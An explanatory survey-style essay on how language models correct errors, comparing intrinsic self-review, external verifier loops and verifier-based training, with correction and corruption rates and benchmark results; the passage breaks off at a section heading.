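# Feedback at inference and verification in training: two ways for language models to correct their errors

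## What self-correction is and where a check can enter

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text piece by piece. When it answers questions, some of its answers are wrong. Self-correction usually refers to methods that get a model to replace a wrong answer with a better one. Researchers use the term for at least three things: a model revising its own work with no new information, a loop in which something outside the model checks each attempt before the model tries again, and a habit of revising that a model acquired in training. A result about one of these is weak evidence about the others, and much of the disagreement over whether models can correct themselves comes from researchers testing different things under the same name. As an alternative to self-correction, developers can use a check only during training, so that the finished model makes fewer mistakes in the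 first place.

### Weights, context and where feedback goes

Two things determine what a model writes. Its weights are the billions of numbers that developers adjust during training. Its context is the text it has to work from at a given moment: the instructions, the question, and the conversation so far, including the model's own earlier answers. Inference means running the finished model, and during inference the weights stay fixed. (Most systems also pick each word with some randomness, which is why the same question can bring a different answer on a second try.)

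Feedback can go into a model's context or into its weights. A user who types "that comes to 12, not 24" adds a line to the context, which the model can use in its next answer. That line is gone when the conversation ends, and the model is just as likely to make the same error for the next person who asks. Some systems save notes and insert them into later contexts, as Reflexion, a method from 2023, does with a memory of past errors. But the notes help only where the software inserts them. Training on feedback changes the weights, so it affects later answers to every user, including answers to questions that nobody gave feedback on. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (Ke, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) similarly divides research on reasoning into methods that use more computation on each question without changing the model and methods that update the model.

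### Attempt, feedback, refinement

The Game of 24 is a convenient example because anyone can check an answer. The player gets four numbers and must reach 24 with basic arithmetic. *Tree of Thoughts* (2023) counts an answer as correct if it is a valid equation that equals 24 and uses each number exactly once. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, a model might first try 1+1+4+6, which makes 12. A correct answer is 4×6×1×1.

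Getting from the first to the second usually takes three stages: an attempt, feedback on the attempt, and a refinement that uses the feedback. Pan, Saxon and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Correcting Large Language Models*, write them as three functions. A language model M turns the task x into an output ŷ. A critic C takes the task and the output and returns feedback c. A refiner R takes all three and returns a new output:

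ŷ = M(x),  c = C(x, ŷ),  y_new = R(x, ŷ, c)

One model can fill all three roles under different prompts, or a separate system can fill each one. The generator is the model that produces the answer. A verifier is anything that judges the answer, such as an ordinary program, a proof checker, or another model. Its feedback may be just the word "wrong", a score, or an explanation of what the error is and where it occurs. Some methods skip the feedback stage and ask for a better version.

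Others go round many times. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, write one turn of such a loop as

yₜ₊₁ ~ π( · | x, yₜ, vₜ, hₜ)

The model π samples the next draft given the task x, the current draft yₜ, the verifier's report vₜ and any earlier drafts and reports hₜ that the system has kept. These inputs are all context, and π itself does not change from turn to turn.

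Pan and colleagues add that some refiners repair the model M instead of the output ŷ, which leads them to sort methods by when correction happens. Training-time correction uses feedback to change the weights before deployment. Post-hoc correction revises a complete answer. Generation-time correction steers the answer while the model is still producing it, often by scoring partial work. In the example, a first step of 1+1=2 leaves 2, 4 and 6, which can't be combined to make 24. A critic that detected this could stop the model at that step, before it produced a wrong answer.

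### Four places for the check

With no outside check, the model receives only its own answer and an instruction to look for problems. It may recompute the sum, find 12, and try multiplication. It may also approve the 12 or, if its first answer was the correct 4×6×1×1, replace it with a wrong one. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) calls this intrinsic self-correction and defines it as revision that relies only on the model's inherent capabilities.

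The second arrangement is an external feedback loop. At inference, a program evaluates each attempt and returns a message, and the model tries again until the program accepts or the budget runs out. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) prints a transcript of GPT-4 in such a loop on these same numbers. The program rejected seven attempts. The fourth was 6/(1/4), which equals 24, but the program rejected it because it leaves out one of the 1s. Later attempts came to 15, 18 and 17, and each time the message gave the value.

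In the transcript, GPT-4's third attempt included a correct solution, (6/(1/4))×1, but the program rejected it as malformed, apparently because GPT-4 had put a sentence of prose before it, against the instruction to write the answer first. The loop then continued for several more rounds. Rejecting a right answer like this is a false rejection, and accepting a wrong one is a false acceptance. A sound verifier never makes a false acceptance, relative to a stated specification, but it can still make false rejections. The specification matters because a checker that tested only whether the value was 24 would have accepted 6/(1/4), which leaves out the second 1.

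The third arrangement moves the program into training. The model attempts many puzzles, the program marks the answers, and the training procedure makes accepted answers more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Developers then release the model without the checker. Given 1, 1, 4 and 6, the model may write 4×6×1×1 immediately, in which case training has raised its pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct. It may instead write 1+1+4+6, work out that this is 12, and go on to a better answer in the same reply. Ke and colleagues treat DeepSeek-R1, an open model released in January 2025, as the landmark for this kind of training. Its developers reported that the habit of revisiting earlier steps emerged from reinforcement learning without anyone programming it.

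A revision of that sort is intrinsic self-correction at inference, because no outside information enters. But the model learned to revise by training against a verifier, so its success does not show that prompting alone would get a model without that training to do the same. The training also does not guarantee that any particular answer is correct, so if this model wrongly writes 12 and stops, no check catches the error.

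The fourth arrangement uses the verifier both in training and at inference. Training can then show the model failed attempts with the verifier's messages and reward good repairs, so that a message such as "evaluates to 12 instead of 24" is more likely to lead to a correct second try. Two early systems took a similar approach. Self-Edit trained a small 110-million-parameter model to repair GPT-3's programs using test results, and Baldur trained models to repair formal proofs using a proof assistant, a program that checks each step of a proof.

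Published classifications do not always separate these four. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025), a benchmark, sorts methods into intrinsic, external and fine-tuned correction, but the fine-tuned category does not specify whether the model also has a checker when it answers. The benchmark lists Reflexion as both intrinsic and external. This has some basis, since Reflexion's experiments used different sources of feedback for different tasks, but it means that readers may not be able to tell from a method's name which arrangement produced a given result.

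### Voting, selecting and asking again

Several techniques raise accuracy by drawing more than one answer, without correcting any of them. In majority voting, or self-consistency, the system asks the model the same question several times and returns the most common answer. If three samples out of five are 1+1+4+6, voting returns 1+1+4+6. Picking the best of several samples requires a judge, such as an arithmetic checker, which would return the single 4×6×1×1 among the same five. In resampling, the system repeats the question without showing the model its earlier attempts, and stops when a verifier accepts an answer.

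Resampling is the easiest of these to mistake for correction because, like a feedback loop, it has a verifier, repeated attempts and a rising success rate. But the model gets no information about its mistakes. The success rate rises because further samples may happen to be correct and the verifier can recognize those that are. To show that feedback helped, an experimenter therefore has to beat resampling with a similar number of attempts, not just improve on the first answer.

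The main surveys disagree on whether picking the best of several samples counts as self-correction. Pan and colleagues include it as a form of generation-time correction. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, exclude both it and majority voting because neither refines an answer, and treat them as baselines that self-correction should beat. The second definition is more useful for asking what feedback contributes.

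### Three questions and the tests they need

Kamoi and colleagues reviewed the field up to May 2024, when some papers reported large gains from self-correction and others reported none or losses. Their diagnosis was that the papers had been answering different questions, often without stating which. They separated three:

1. Can a model improve its best possible first answer by its inherent ability alone?
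2. Can it do so with external information, such as tools, retrieved documents or extra training?
3. Is the final answer better than what other methods would give?

The "best possible" first answer is one produced with full effort, using whatever information the correcting stage will have. The survey calls an experiment fair if it meets this condition. Using a code interpreter only for correction is fair, because there is nothing to run until the model has written a program. Using a search engine only for correction is unfair, because the model could have searched before answering. A system that does this may still be worth building, and testing it can still answer the third question, which concerns only the final output and requires comparison with strong competitors that use similar amounts of compute. But the test cannot show that correction improved on the best first answer. For the same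 reason, someone who trains a reviser should put similar effort into training the model that writes the first draft.

A weak first prompt is the crudest way for a test of self-correction to fail. Self-Refine, a 2023 method in which one model drafts, criticizes and rewrites, reported improvements in dialogue. Kamoi and colleagues found that its prompt for the first response described the desired reply as "not interesting" and "not very engaging", while the feedback stage scored replies on interest and engagement, so some improvement was more or less guaranteed. The equivalent in the Game of 24 would be to give the model the four numbers, mention the target of 24 only in the feedback, and credit the second attempt to self-correction. Huang and colleagues tried a clearer first prompt on another Self-Refine task, writing a text that includes a list of given concepts. When the prompt clearly asked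 for all of them, the first draft scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

The survey's other test is whether a set-up is realistic, meaning that someone could run it in an actual application. Oracle feedback, which draws on the known correct answer, fails. The inflation it causes is easy to work out. Let a be the share of first answers that are right, c the correction rate (the share of wrong answers that revision makes right) and k the corruption rate (the share of right answers that revision makes wrong). Accuracy after one revision is

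a(1 − k) + (1 − a)c

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly at first, and revision corrects 20% of its wrong answers but corrupts 10% of its right ones. Revision then corrects 6 answers and corrupts 7, so accuracy falls to 69%. If the experimenter instead uses the answer key to revise only the wrong answers, no right answers are corrupted, and accuracy rises to a + (1 − a)c, or 76%, where a is the initial accuracy and c is the correction rate. The model's ability to revise hasn't changed, and under this rule its score cannot fall, however bad its judgement. RCI, a 2023 prompting method, used the answer key in this way, and one of the Reflexion experiments built its feedback from a comparison with the true answer. Stechly and colleagues point out that the problem is worse with multiple-choice questions, because a program that never repeats an answer will find the right one among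 n options after at most n − 1 rejections.

A verifier can be perfectly accurate without being an oracle, that is, without having access to the correct answer. The program that evaluates 1+1+4+6 needs only the rules and the four numbers. Arithmetic word problems usually have no such program, so an experimenter who reports "wrong" after each attempt has probably looked up the answer.

### What researchers believed in 2024

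By these standards, Kamoi and colleagues found no major work showing that a model could correct itself on general tasks using feedback it had produced by prompting alone. They made an exception for tasks where checking is much easier than answering. For example, a model asked to name politicians born in New York can check each name on its list separately. Self-correction worked well with reliable external feedback, and earlier studies largely agreed on this. Training also enabled self-correction, though many methods that trained models to write feedback used more than 100,000 examples. The third question stayed open because few papers had compared self-correction with strong alternatives. Kamoi and colleagues identified feedback as the bottleneck, because models could refine an answer when given good feedback but could seldom produce good feedback on their own answers.

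That conclusion rested on experiments with models such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which predate the reasoning models that developers trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o1 appeared in September 2024, and a later version of the survey mentions it as a new development but doesn't analyse it in depth. More recent work has tended to drop the general question. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026), for example, argues that the answer may differ from task to task. The idea that good feedback is the hard part also needs qualifying. Jiang and colleagues tested 19 models on texts that had to meet explicit constraints, such as an exact word count. They gave the models correct reports of every remaining fault and allowed eight revisions. Average success ranged from 17.4% for the weakest model to 99.8% for the strongest.

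## Models reviewing their own answers without new information

The earliest results on intrinsic self-correction suggested that a second look was often enough to improve an answer.

### Self-Refine

In *Self-Refine*, Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model, without further training, to draft, criticize and rewrite its answers, giving it a separate prompt for each step. The rewriting prompt contains every earlier draft and comment, so that the model can avoid repeating a mistake. The loop ends after four rounds, or sooner if the model's feedback is that the draft needs no more work. The prompts contain a few worked examples, in which each comment identifies a particular fault and proposes a particular change. In one illustration, a model writes a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n one at a time. Its feedback is that this is slow and that the formula n(n+1)/2 would be better,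 and its next version uses the formula.

Across seven tasks and three models (GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4), scores rose by about 20 percentage points on average. GPT-4's dialogue replies went from 25.4 to 74.6 on a preference measure. But scores barely changed on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics word problems. GPT-4 went from 92.9% to 93.1%, ChatGPT from 74.8% to 75.0%, and GPT-3.5 stayed at 64.1%. Madaan and colleagues attributed this to the feedback, since 94% of ChatGPT's comments on its own solutions were that everything looked good. When an outside source identified which answers were wrong, the gain rose above 5 points.

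Many of the large gains came on tasks that people or GPT-4 scored by preference, and weak first prompts had inflated the gains on at least two tasks. The content of the feedback mattered. When ChatGPT had to reverse the sentiment of a review, it scored 43.2 with specific feedback, 31.2 with generic feedback and 0 with none. But we can't tell from this result whether the feedback helped by finding faults or by restating what the task required.

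### The tests by Huang and colleagues

Huang and colleagues began by asking why a model that can correct its answer didn't give the correct answer the first time. They used tasks on which earlier papers had reported large gains: GSM8K, the multiple-choice questions of CommonSenseQA, and HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. The model answered, reviewed its answer, and answered again using the review, for up to two rounds. They tested GPT-3.5 on the full test sets and the other models on samples of 200 questions, or 100 for HotpotQA.

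They ran these tests both with oracle feedback and without it, when the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
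| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |

GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K questions correctly. After it reviewed its answers once, 183 were right, and after a second review, 178 were. When researchers used the answer key to keep it from changing right answers, its score rose to 195.

Individual transcripts show that review can both correct and introduce errors. In one problem, GPT-3.5 had to calculate the cost of $2 gift bags for 16 invited guests, allowing 0.75 bags per guest because a quarter would not come. It first applied the reduction twice and got $18, then corrected the answer to $24 on review. In another, it correctly calculated that two yogurts a day for 30 days, at four for $5, cost $75. When then prompted to "find problems with your answer", it wrote that it had made a mistake and ended with a wrong total.

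That prompt presupposes that there are problems to find, so Huang and colleagues also tried three more neutral wordings on GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2. With the mildest wording, GPT-4-Turbo answered only one fewer question in 200 correctly on GSM8K, but neither model improved on its first answers with any of the three. Zhang, Wang and colleagues later examined such failures in *Understanding the Dark Side of LLMs' Intrinsic Self-Correction* and found that answers wavered from round to round and that the review prompt itself introduced a bias.

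Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a well-trained model's first answer is already its best response to the question. A review prompt adds no information about the problem, so it can easily push the model towards a worse answer. This is plausible for multiple-choice questions, where the wrong options tend to look reasonable and any pressure to reconsider makes the model more likely to choose one. It is less convincing where the model had little room to work before answering, because a second pass adds computation, and some problems need more computation than the first answer used.

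They also tested debate, in which several copies of a model read one another's answers and then answer again. Three copies of GPT-3.5 reached 83.2% on GSM8K after one round of debate (six responses in total) and 83.0% after two (nine responses), against 76.7% for a single answer. Majority voting over the same number of independent answers was more accurate, reaching 85.3% with six and 88.2% with nine. Debate also uses more compute for the same number of responses, since each copy has to process the others' answers.

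### Counting what a review fixes and what it breaks

A total such as 183 out of 200 leaves out how many answers the review fixed and how many it broke. Reitich (2026), in *Correction and Corruption*, proposes a paired audit to recover both numbers: for each question, the experimenter records whether the answer was right before the review and whether it was right afterwards, using the same test both times. Write p for the initial accuracy, c for the correction rate and γ for the corruption rate. Subtracting p from the earlier formula for accuracy after one revision leaves

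change in accuracy = (1 − p)c − pγ

This is bookkeeping, and it holds exactly on any sample where someone has counted both kinds of change. Accuracy rises only if

c / γ > p / (1 − p)

If a model's initial accuracy is 75%, reviewing its answers improves accuracy only if the correction rate is more than 3 times the corruption rate. At 95%, it must be more than 19 times as high, because there are 19 right answers for every wrong one. A model that breaks 1% of its right answers must then fix more than 19% of its wrong ones. If it breaks more than 1 in 19 of its right answers, or about 5.3%, it loses accuracy even if it fixes every error.

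Reitich applies this to GPT-4's result on GSM8K. Only nine of the 200 original answers were wrong, so GPT-4 fixed between 0 and 9 answers in its review. It lost eight correct answers overall, so it must have broken between 8 and 17. The published totals are consistent with any correction rate from 0 to 100%. They also leave the strength of the evidence uncertain. Chance is an unlikely explanation if GPT-4 broke eight answers and fixed none, but if it broke 17 and fixed nine, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about one time in six.

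The oracle result is easier to interpret because the procedure never revised a right answer, so the rise from 191 to 195 must consist of exactly four corrections. If the unaided review also corrected four answers, it must have changed twelve right answers to wrong ones.

### Repeated reviews

If the same two rates apply in every round, accuracy after the next round is

pₜ₊₁ = pₜ(1 − γ) + (1 − pₜ)c

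Accuracy stops moving when the answers fixed and broken in a round are equal in number. Setting pₜ₊₁ equal to pₜ gives that level:

p* = c / (c + γ)

Subtracting p* from both sides of the first equation shows how accuracy approaches it:

pₜ − p* = (1 − c − γ)ᵗ (p₀ − p*)

Each round multiplies the remaining gap between accuracy and its limit by 1 − c − γ. Yang, Zhang and colleagues derive a formula of the same form in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and report that it fits measured curves well. They call the limit an upper bound, but it is one only for a model that starts below it.

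With c = 0.20 and γ = 0.02, the limit is 0.20/0.22, or about 91%, wherever the model starts:

| Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 82.4% | 84.3% | 85.7% | 90.9% |
| 95.0% | 94.1% | 93.4% | 92.9% | 90.9% |

So the same reviewing behaviour helps the model that starts at 80% and harms the one that starts at 95%. The break-even condition for a single round is the same comparison, since c/γ exceeds p/(1 − p) exactly when p is below c/(c + γ).

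GPT-4's rates can also be estimated if they are assumed to be constant. Its three totals on GSM8K (191, 183 and 178) fit a correction rate of about 32% and a corruption rate of about 5.7%. At those rates, the first review fixed about three answers and broke about eleven, and further rounds would lower accuracy towards 85%. But three totals are just enough to determine two rates, so the fit is no evidence that the rates were constant. GPT-4-Turbo's totals on the same test were 183, 176 and 180, which no pair of constant rates can produce, though the final rise of four questions may be chance.

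The correction rate is unlikely to stay constant, because models tend to fix the easiest errors first, so the rate should fall in later rounds. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models their own wrong answers to GSM8K problems. One review fixed 26.8% of GPT-3.5's errors, 29.1% of Claude 3 Haiku's and 16.7% of DeepSeek-Chat's. At those rates, three reviews would fix 61%, 64% and 42%. In a separate test with up to three rounds of checking and re-solving, the models fixed 68%, 61% and 20%. The constant-rate prediction is roughly right for the first two models but far too high for DeepSeek-Chat, which made almost no progress after the first round.

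Li attributes this to stronger models making deeper errors, such as misreading the problem, while weaker models make arithmetic mistakes. If so, review helps less as models improve, because p rises while c falls. The evidence is thin because DeepSeek-Chat made only 30 errors, so its correction rate could be anywhere from 6% to 35%, and because the models classified their own errors.

The rates also depend on which questions are in the sample. Reitich found that rates estimated on one mixture of easy and hard arithmetic problems could give poor predictions for another mixture, and that using separate rates for each difficulty level reduced the error on average. The assumption can also fail in a loop like Self-Refine, where each new draft depends on everything written so far, so two wrong drafts with different histories may have quite different chances of being fixed.

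### What newer models do

In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) applied this accounting to 29 open-weight models on GSM8K, BoolQ (yes/no questions about a passage) and Corr2Cause (questions about whether a causal claim follows from stated correlations). Always accepting the revised answer lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and test, including 20 of the 28 on BoolQ.

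Models that gained accuracy overall often still changed many right answers to wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B gained 25.5 points on GSM8K by fixing 381 answers and breaking 44, which was 19.1% of the answers it had originally got right. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B also broke 44, but it had started with 1,049 right answers, so it broke only 4.2% of them. It also fixed a larger share of its errors than Llama did, yet Llama would look like the better reviser if judged by net gain alone.

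Llama's gain is also less impressive than it looks. Its initial accuracy was 17.4%, on a test where Huang and colleagues had measured 62% for Llama-2, an older but larger model. With a better set-up, Llama's first answers would probably have been much more accurate, in which case part of the gain came from repairing avoidable errors.

*Self-Correction as Feedback Control* (Liu and Meng, April 2026) tested repeated review on GSM8K, a harder mathematics set (MATH) and yes/no questions that need several steps of reasoning (StrategyQA). OpenAI's o3-mini gained 3.4 points, Claude Opus 4.6 gained 0.6, and o4-mini broke even. These three models had corruption rates below about 0.5%, while GPT-5 and the remaining models had higher rates and lost accuracy. GPT-5's loss shows that a much stronger model than those of 2023 can still do worse after reviewing its own work.

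The 0.5% figure is about what the break-even formula gives for a model that is 95% accurate and fixes a tenth of its errors, so it shouldn't be taken as a general threshold. On harder tests, a model can change far more of its right answers to wrong ones and still gain accuracy. In an extreme case from *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, DeepSeek V3.1 reviewed its answers to multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. It abandoned 63% of its right answers, but its accuracy still rose from 13.5% to 20.0% because it had so few right answers to lose. The model seems to have been answering the questions again more than finding errors in its first answers.

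The same study also reports the clearest success for intrinsic self-correction. In a satisfiability problem (SAT), the model must choose true or false for each variable so that a logical formula comes out true. Finding such a choice can be very hard, but checking one is straightforward. All five models improved. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% without making any right answers wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro went from 97% to 100%. Even a model with high initial accuracy can improve when its corruption rate is zero. On a separate reasoning benchmark, gains were also larger on subtasks where answers were easier to check.

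In *Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction*, Zou, Wei and colleagues (2026) ran Self-Refine on 170 competition problems in November 2026. Accuracy rose for all four models, from 23.5% to 30.6% for GPT-5.6 Luna, 38.8% to 51.2% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 52.9% to 61.8% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, and 53.5% to 57.6% for Qwen3.6. Across the four models, 17.3% of wrong answers were corrected and 4.5% of right answers became wrong. Self-Refine had gained almost nothing on mathematics in 2023, so these results are good evidence against the view that prompted review cannot help with reasoning.

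Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about review itself. First, Zou and colleagues switched off the models' thinking mode, the long private reasoning models can do before answering, and Self-Refine may have restored some of the lost computation. Second, their comparison with majority voting was weak. Voting over three answers averaged 39.6%, below the 42.2% for a single first answer, but they had set the models' randomness to zero, which leaves little variety among the answers.

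Putting results from several of these studies side by side shows how much depends on initial accuracy. The "ratio needed" is p/(1 − p).

| Model and test | Source | First accuracy | Correction rate | Corruption rate | Ratio of the two | Ratio needed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1, Humanity's Last Exam | *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* | 13.5% | 17.3% | 63.0% | 0.3 | 0.2 | +6.5 |
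| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | Zhang | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 1.8 | 0.2 | +25.5 |
| Four models, competition problems | Zou and colleagues | 42.2% | 17.3% | 4.5% | 3.8 | 0.7 | +8.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, GSM8K | Zhang | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 11.5 | 3.9 | +6.5 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, BoolQ | Zhang | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 6.4 | 8.4 | −1.1 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, GSM8K | Zhang | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 10.7 | 12.3 | −0.3 |
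| Gemini 3 Pro, SAT | *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* | 97.0% | 100% | 0% | no limit | 32 | +3.0 |

Llama-3.1-70B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus lost accuracy even though they were several times more likely to correct a wrong answer than to change a right one to a wrong one. Phi's loss is tiny, and about half of its reasoning traces hit a length limit before they were complete. A model that started at 95% accuracy and revised its answers at the rates from the competition problems would lose about 3.4 points.

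### The wording of the review

Prompts can change how often a model fixes wrong answers and how often it breaks correct ones. Zhang gave 11 models the same initial BoolQ answers and five different review instructions, which ranged from strong encouragement to keep the answer to strong encouragement to change it. All five lowered average accuracy, the neutral one least. The more forceful instructions to switch added more broken answers than fixed ones. Changing the answer to a yes/no question either corrects an error or introduces one, so encouraging change helps only if the model can tell which of its answers are wrong.

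A cautious enough prompt can eliminate the harm. When Liu and Meng told GPT-4o-mini to verify its answer before revising, its corruption rate fell from 2% to zero, and a loss of 6.2 points became a gain of 0.2. In one of Zhang's tests, the prompt told OLMo-3-7B to keep its answer unless it could identify a concrete contradiction. The system kept nearly every answer, though in about a third of cases this was because the model gave no clear decision and the software defaulted to the original. Accuracy stayed at 533 correct answers out of 1,319. Both prompts produced almost no improvement, and Liu and Meng suspect that raising the correction rate takes training.

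Some evidence suggests that models can correct themselves more often than they do. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) compared how 14 models handled the same error in a user's message and in their own output. On average, the models failed to correct 64.5% of the errors in their own output that they could correct in a user's message. Adding "Wait" after the faulty output reduced this rate by 89.3%. The word adds no information about the problem, so the models must already have been able to fix many of these errors. However, the benchmark starts from outputs known to contain errors, and a prompt that leads a model to change a wrong answer may also lead it to change a right one.

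### Reviewing only some answers

Reviewing a correct answer can make it wrong, so one option is to review only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained small classifiers, called gates, to choose them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence in it. For Qwen2.5-7B on BoolQ, reviewing everything lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while gated review raised it to 86.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM8K, reviewing everything already improved accuracy, and the gate added only 0.6 points more. For Qwen3-Coder-30B on Corr2Cause, reviewing everything raised accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but gated review left it at 56.1%.

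A gate should therefore have to beat two simple policies, never reviewing and always reviewing. Compared with the first answers alone, Llama's gate would have appeared to gain 26 points, but nearly all of that gain came from the review itself. Gates also need labelled examples from the task, so someone has to know the correct answers to a set of similar questions. Zhang calls the results exploratory, because the surviving records do not confirm in every case that tuning and testing used different questions.

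### Which version of "models cannot self-correct" survives

Language models have improved their reasoning answers without outside information, both on competition mathematics and on logic puzzles that are easy to check, so the claim that they can never do this is false. Even in 2023, the evidence for that claim covered too few prompts and models to establish a general inability.

Asking a trained model to review its own answer does not dependably make it more accurate. The risk of lowering accuracy is greatest when the model is already right most of the time and cannot easily check its answer, because spoiling a few per cent of its correct answers can then cancel the gains from fixing a fair share of its wrong ones. Better models do not necessarily avoid this problem, since they have fewer errors to fix and more correct answers to spoil. Their ability to judge their own answers is also limited.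 In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, GPT-5.4-mini produced a correct answer among eight attempts on 54.7% of competition problems but picked a correct one on only 41.9%.

Huang and colleagues' objection about compute also still applies. A review uses extra computation that could instead go into a longer first attempt or a vote among several attempts. None of these newer results shows a prompted review beating a well-run vote that uses the same amount of compute, so review may not be the best use of it even where it clearly raises accuracy.

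## Whether checking an answer is easier than producing one

The case for letting a model review its own answers rests on an everyday intuition: it is easier to see that a finished Sudoku grid is right than to fill one in. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, complained that researchers had applied this intuition to language models without ever justifying it. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

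1. Many problems are easier to check than to solve.
2. Language models share this advantage, and judge answers more reliably than they produce them.
3. A model's errors in checking differ enough from its errors in solving that it doesn't simply approve its own mistakes.
4. A model that has detected an error can repair it.

### Which problems are easier to check

Graph colouring shows the difference between checking and solving. The task is to colour the points of a network with a limited number of colours so that no two linked points match. Finding a colouring may mean searching through a vast number of combinations, but a program can check a proposed colouring by looking at each link once. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a program can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that the hardest problems in NP cannot be solved quickly, though nobody has proved it.

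The difficulty of checking also depends on the answer. A program can test a plan by carrying out its steps. If the answer is that no plan exists, there are no steps to test, and confirming it may take as much work as solving the problem. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) gave OpenAI's o1-preview 100 planning problems with impossible goals. The model recognized 27 as impossible and wrote full plans for 54.

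Facts are different because a reader cannot tell whether "Paris is the capital of France" is true from the sentence alone. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) therefore distinguish three gaps between generating and verifying in *The Future of Facts*. The computational gap is the one in graph colouring. The factual gap is between recalling a name and recognizing it, and the aesthetic gap is between writing well and recognizing good writing.

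Some evidence that the type of task matters comes from Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, who tested 37 open models of up to 72 billion parameters on nine benchmarks. Having a model check answers helped most on Sudoku, logical satisfiability and two sets of mathematics problems. It helped less on general knowledge, science questions and matrix multiplication. Their explanation is that checking a factual answer takes much the same knowledge as giving it, and that checking a matrix product means doing the multiplication again. (A randomized shortcut for checking matrix products does exist, but a model that simply recalculates gets no benefit from it.)

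### GPT-4 as its own verifier

Stechly and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 could make use of easy checks on four tasks where a program can judge any answer. The tasks were the Game of 24, graph colouring, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a hand moves blocks one at a time into a required arrangement. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with misleading names for the actions and conditions, so a move might become "succumb object a".

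GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind. Under a separate prompt, it then judged and criticized its answer. If it rejected the answer, it tried again with all its earlier attempts and criticisms in the context, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a sound verifier judged the answers and reported either that the answer was wrong, what the first error was, or what all the errors were. The experimenters also tried resampling with the sound verifier.

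| Task | One attempt | Self-critique | Sound verifier, "wrong" only | Sound verifier, first error | Sound verifier, all errors | Resampling, 15 tries | Resampling, 25 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | – | 28% | 42% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 40% | 44% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 83% | 68% | 72% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 6% | 9% | 14% |

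Self-critique lowered accuracy on three of the four tasks. The fall in graph colouring is worse than it looks, because at an initial accuracy of 16%, the correction rate needed to be only about a fifth of the corruption rate to break even.

A separate test of GPT-4's verdicts shows why:

| Task | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 20.7% | 10.4% |
| Graph colouring | 95.8% | 6.5% |
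| Blocksworld | 15.5% | 18.6% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 97.1% | 0.5% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 accepted only 5 of 118 correct colourings (4.2%) and 6.5% of the wrong ones, so its approval was, if anything, weak evidence that a colouring was wrong. A rule that rejected everything would have been right more often. In the self-critique loop, GPT-4 therefore discarded nearly all its correct colourings and continued until it ran out of rounds.

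GPT-4's criticisms were no better than its verdicts. It referred to links that weren't in the graph and misjudged whether the conditions for an action held. In the Game of 24, it even rejected some expressions it had correctly calculated as 24.

Blocksworld was the exception. GPT-4 could usually tell good plans from bad ones there, and self-critique raised its accuracy from 40% to 55%, although every version of the sound verifier did better.

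The content of the feedback mattered little on most tasks. Stechly and colleagues conclude that the gains came largely from having many guesses and a sound verifier to pick out a good one. Resampling also keeps the prompt from growing with every failure, which makes 25 tries practical, and with 25 tries it gave the best result on three tasks. A majority vote over 15 answers, with no verifier, barely changed accuracy on any of them. But their conclusion doesn't fit Blocksworld, where naming the first error raised accuracy from 60% to 87%, compared with 68% for resampling with the same number of tries. With 100 problems per task, chance could easily produce the small differences elsewhere in the table, but not the gap on Blocksworld.

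### Retrieval or reasoning

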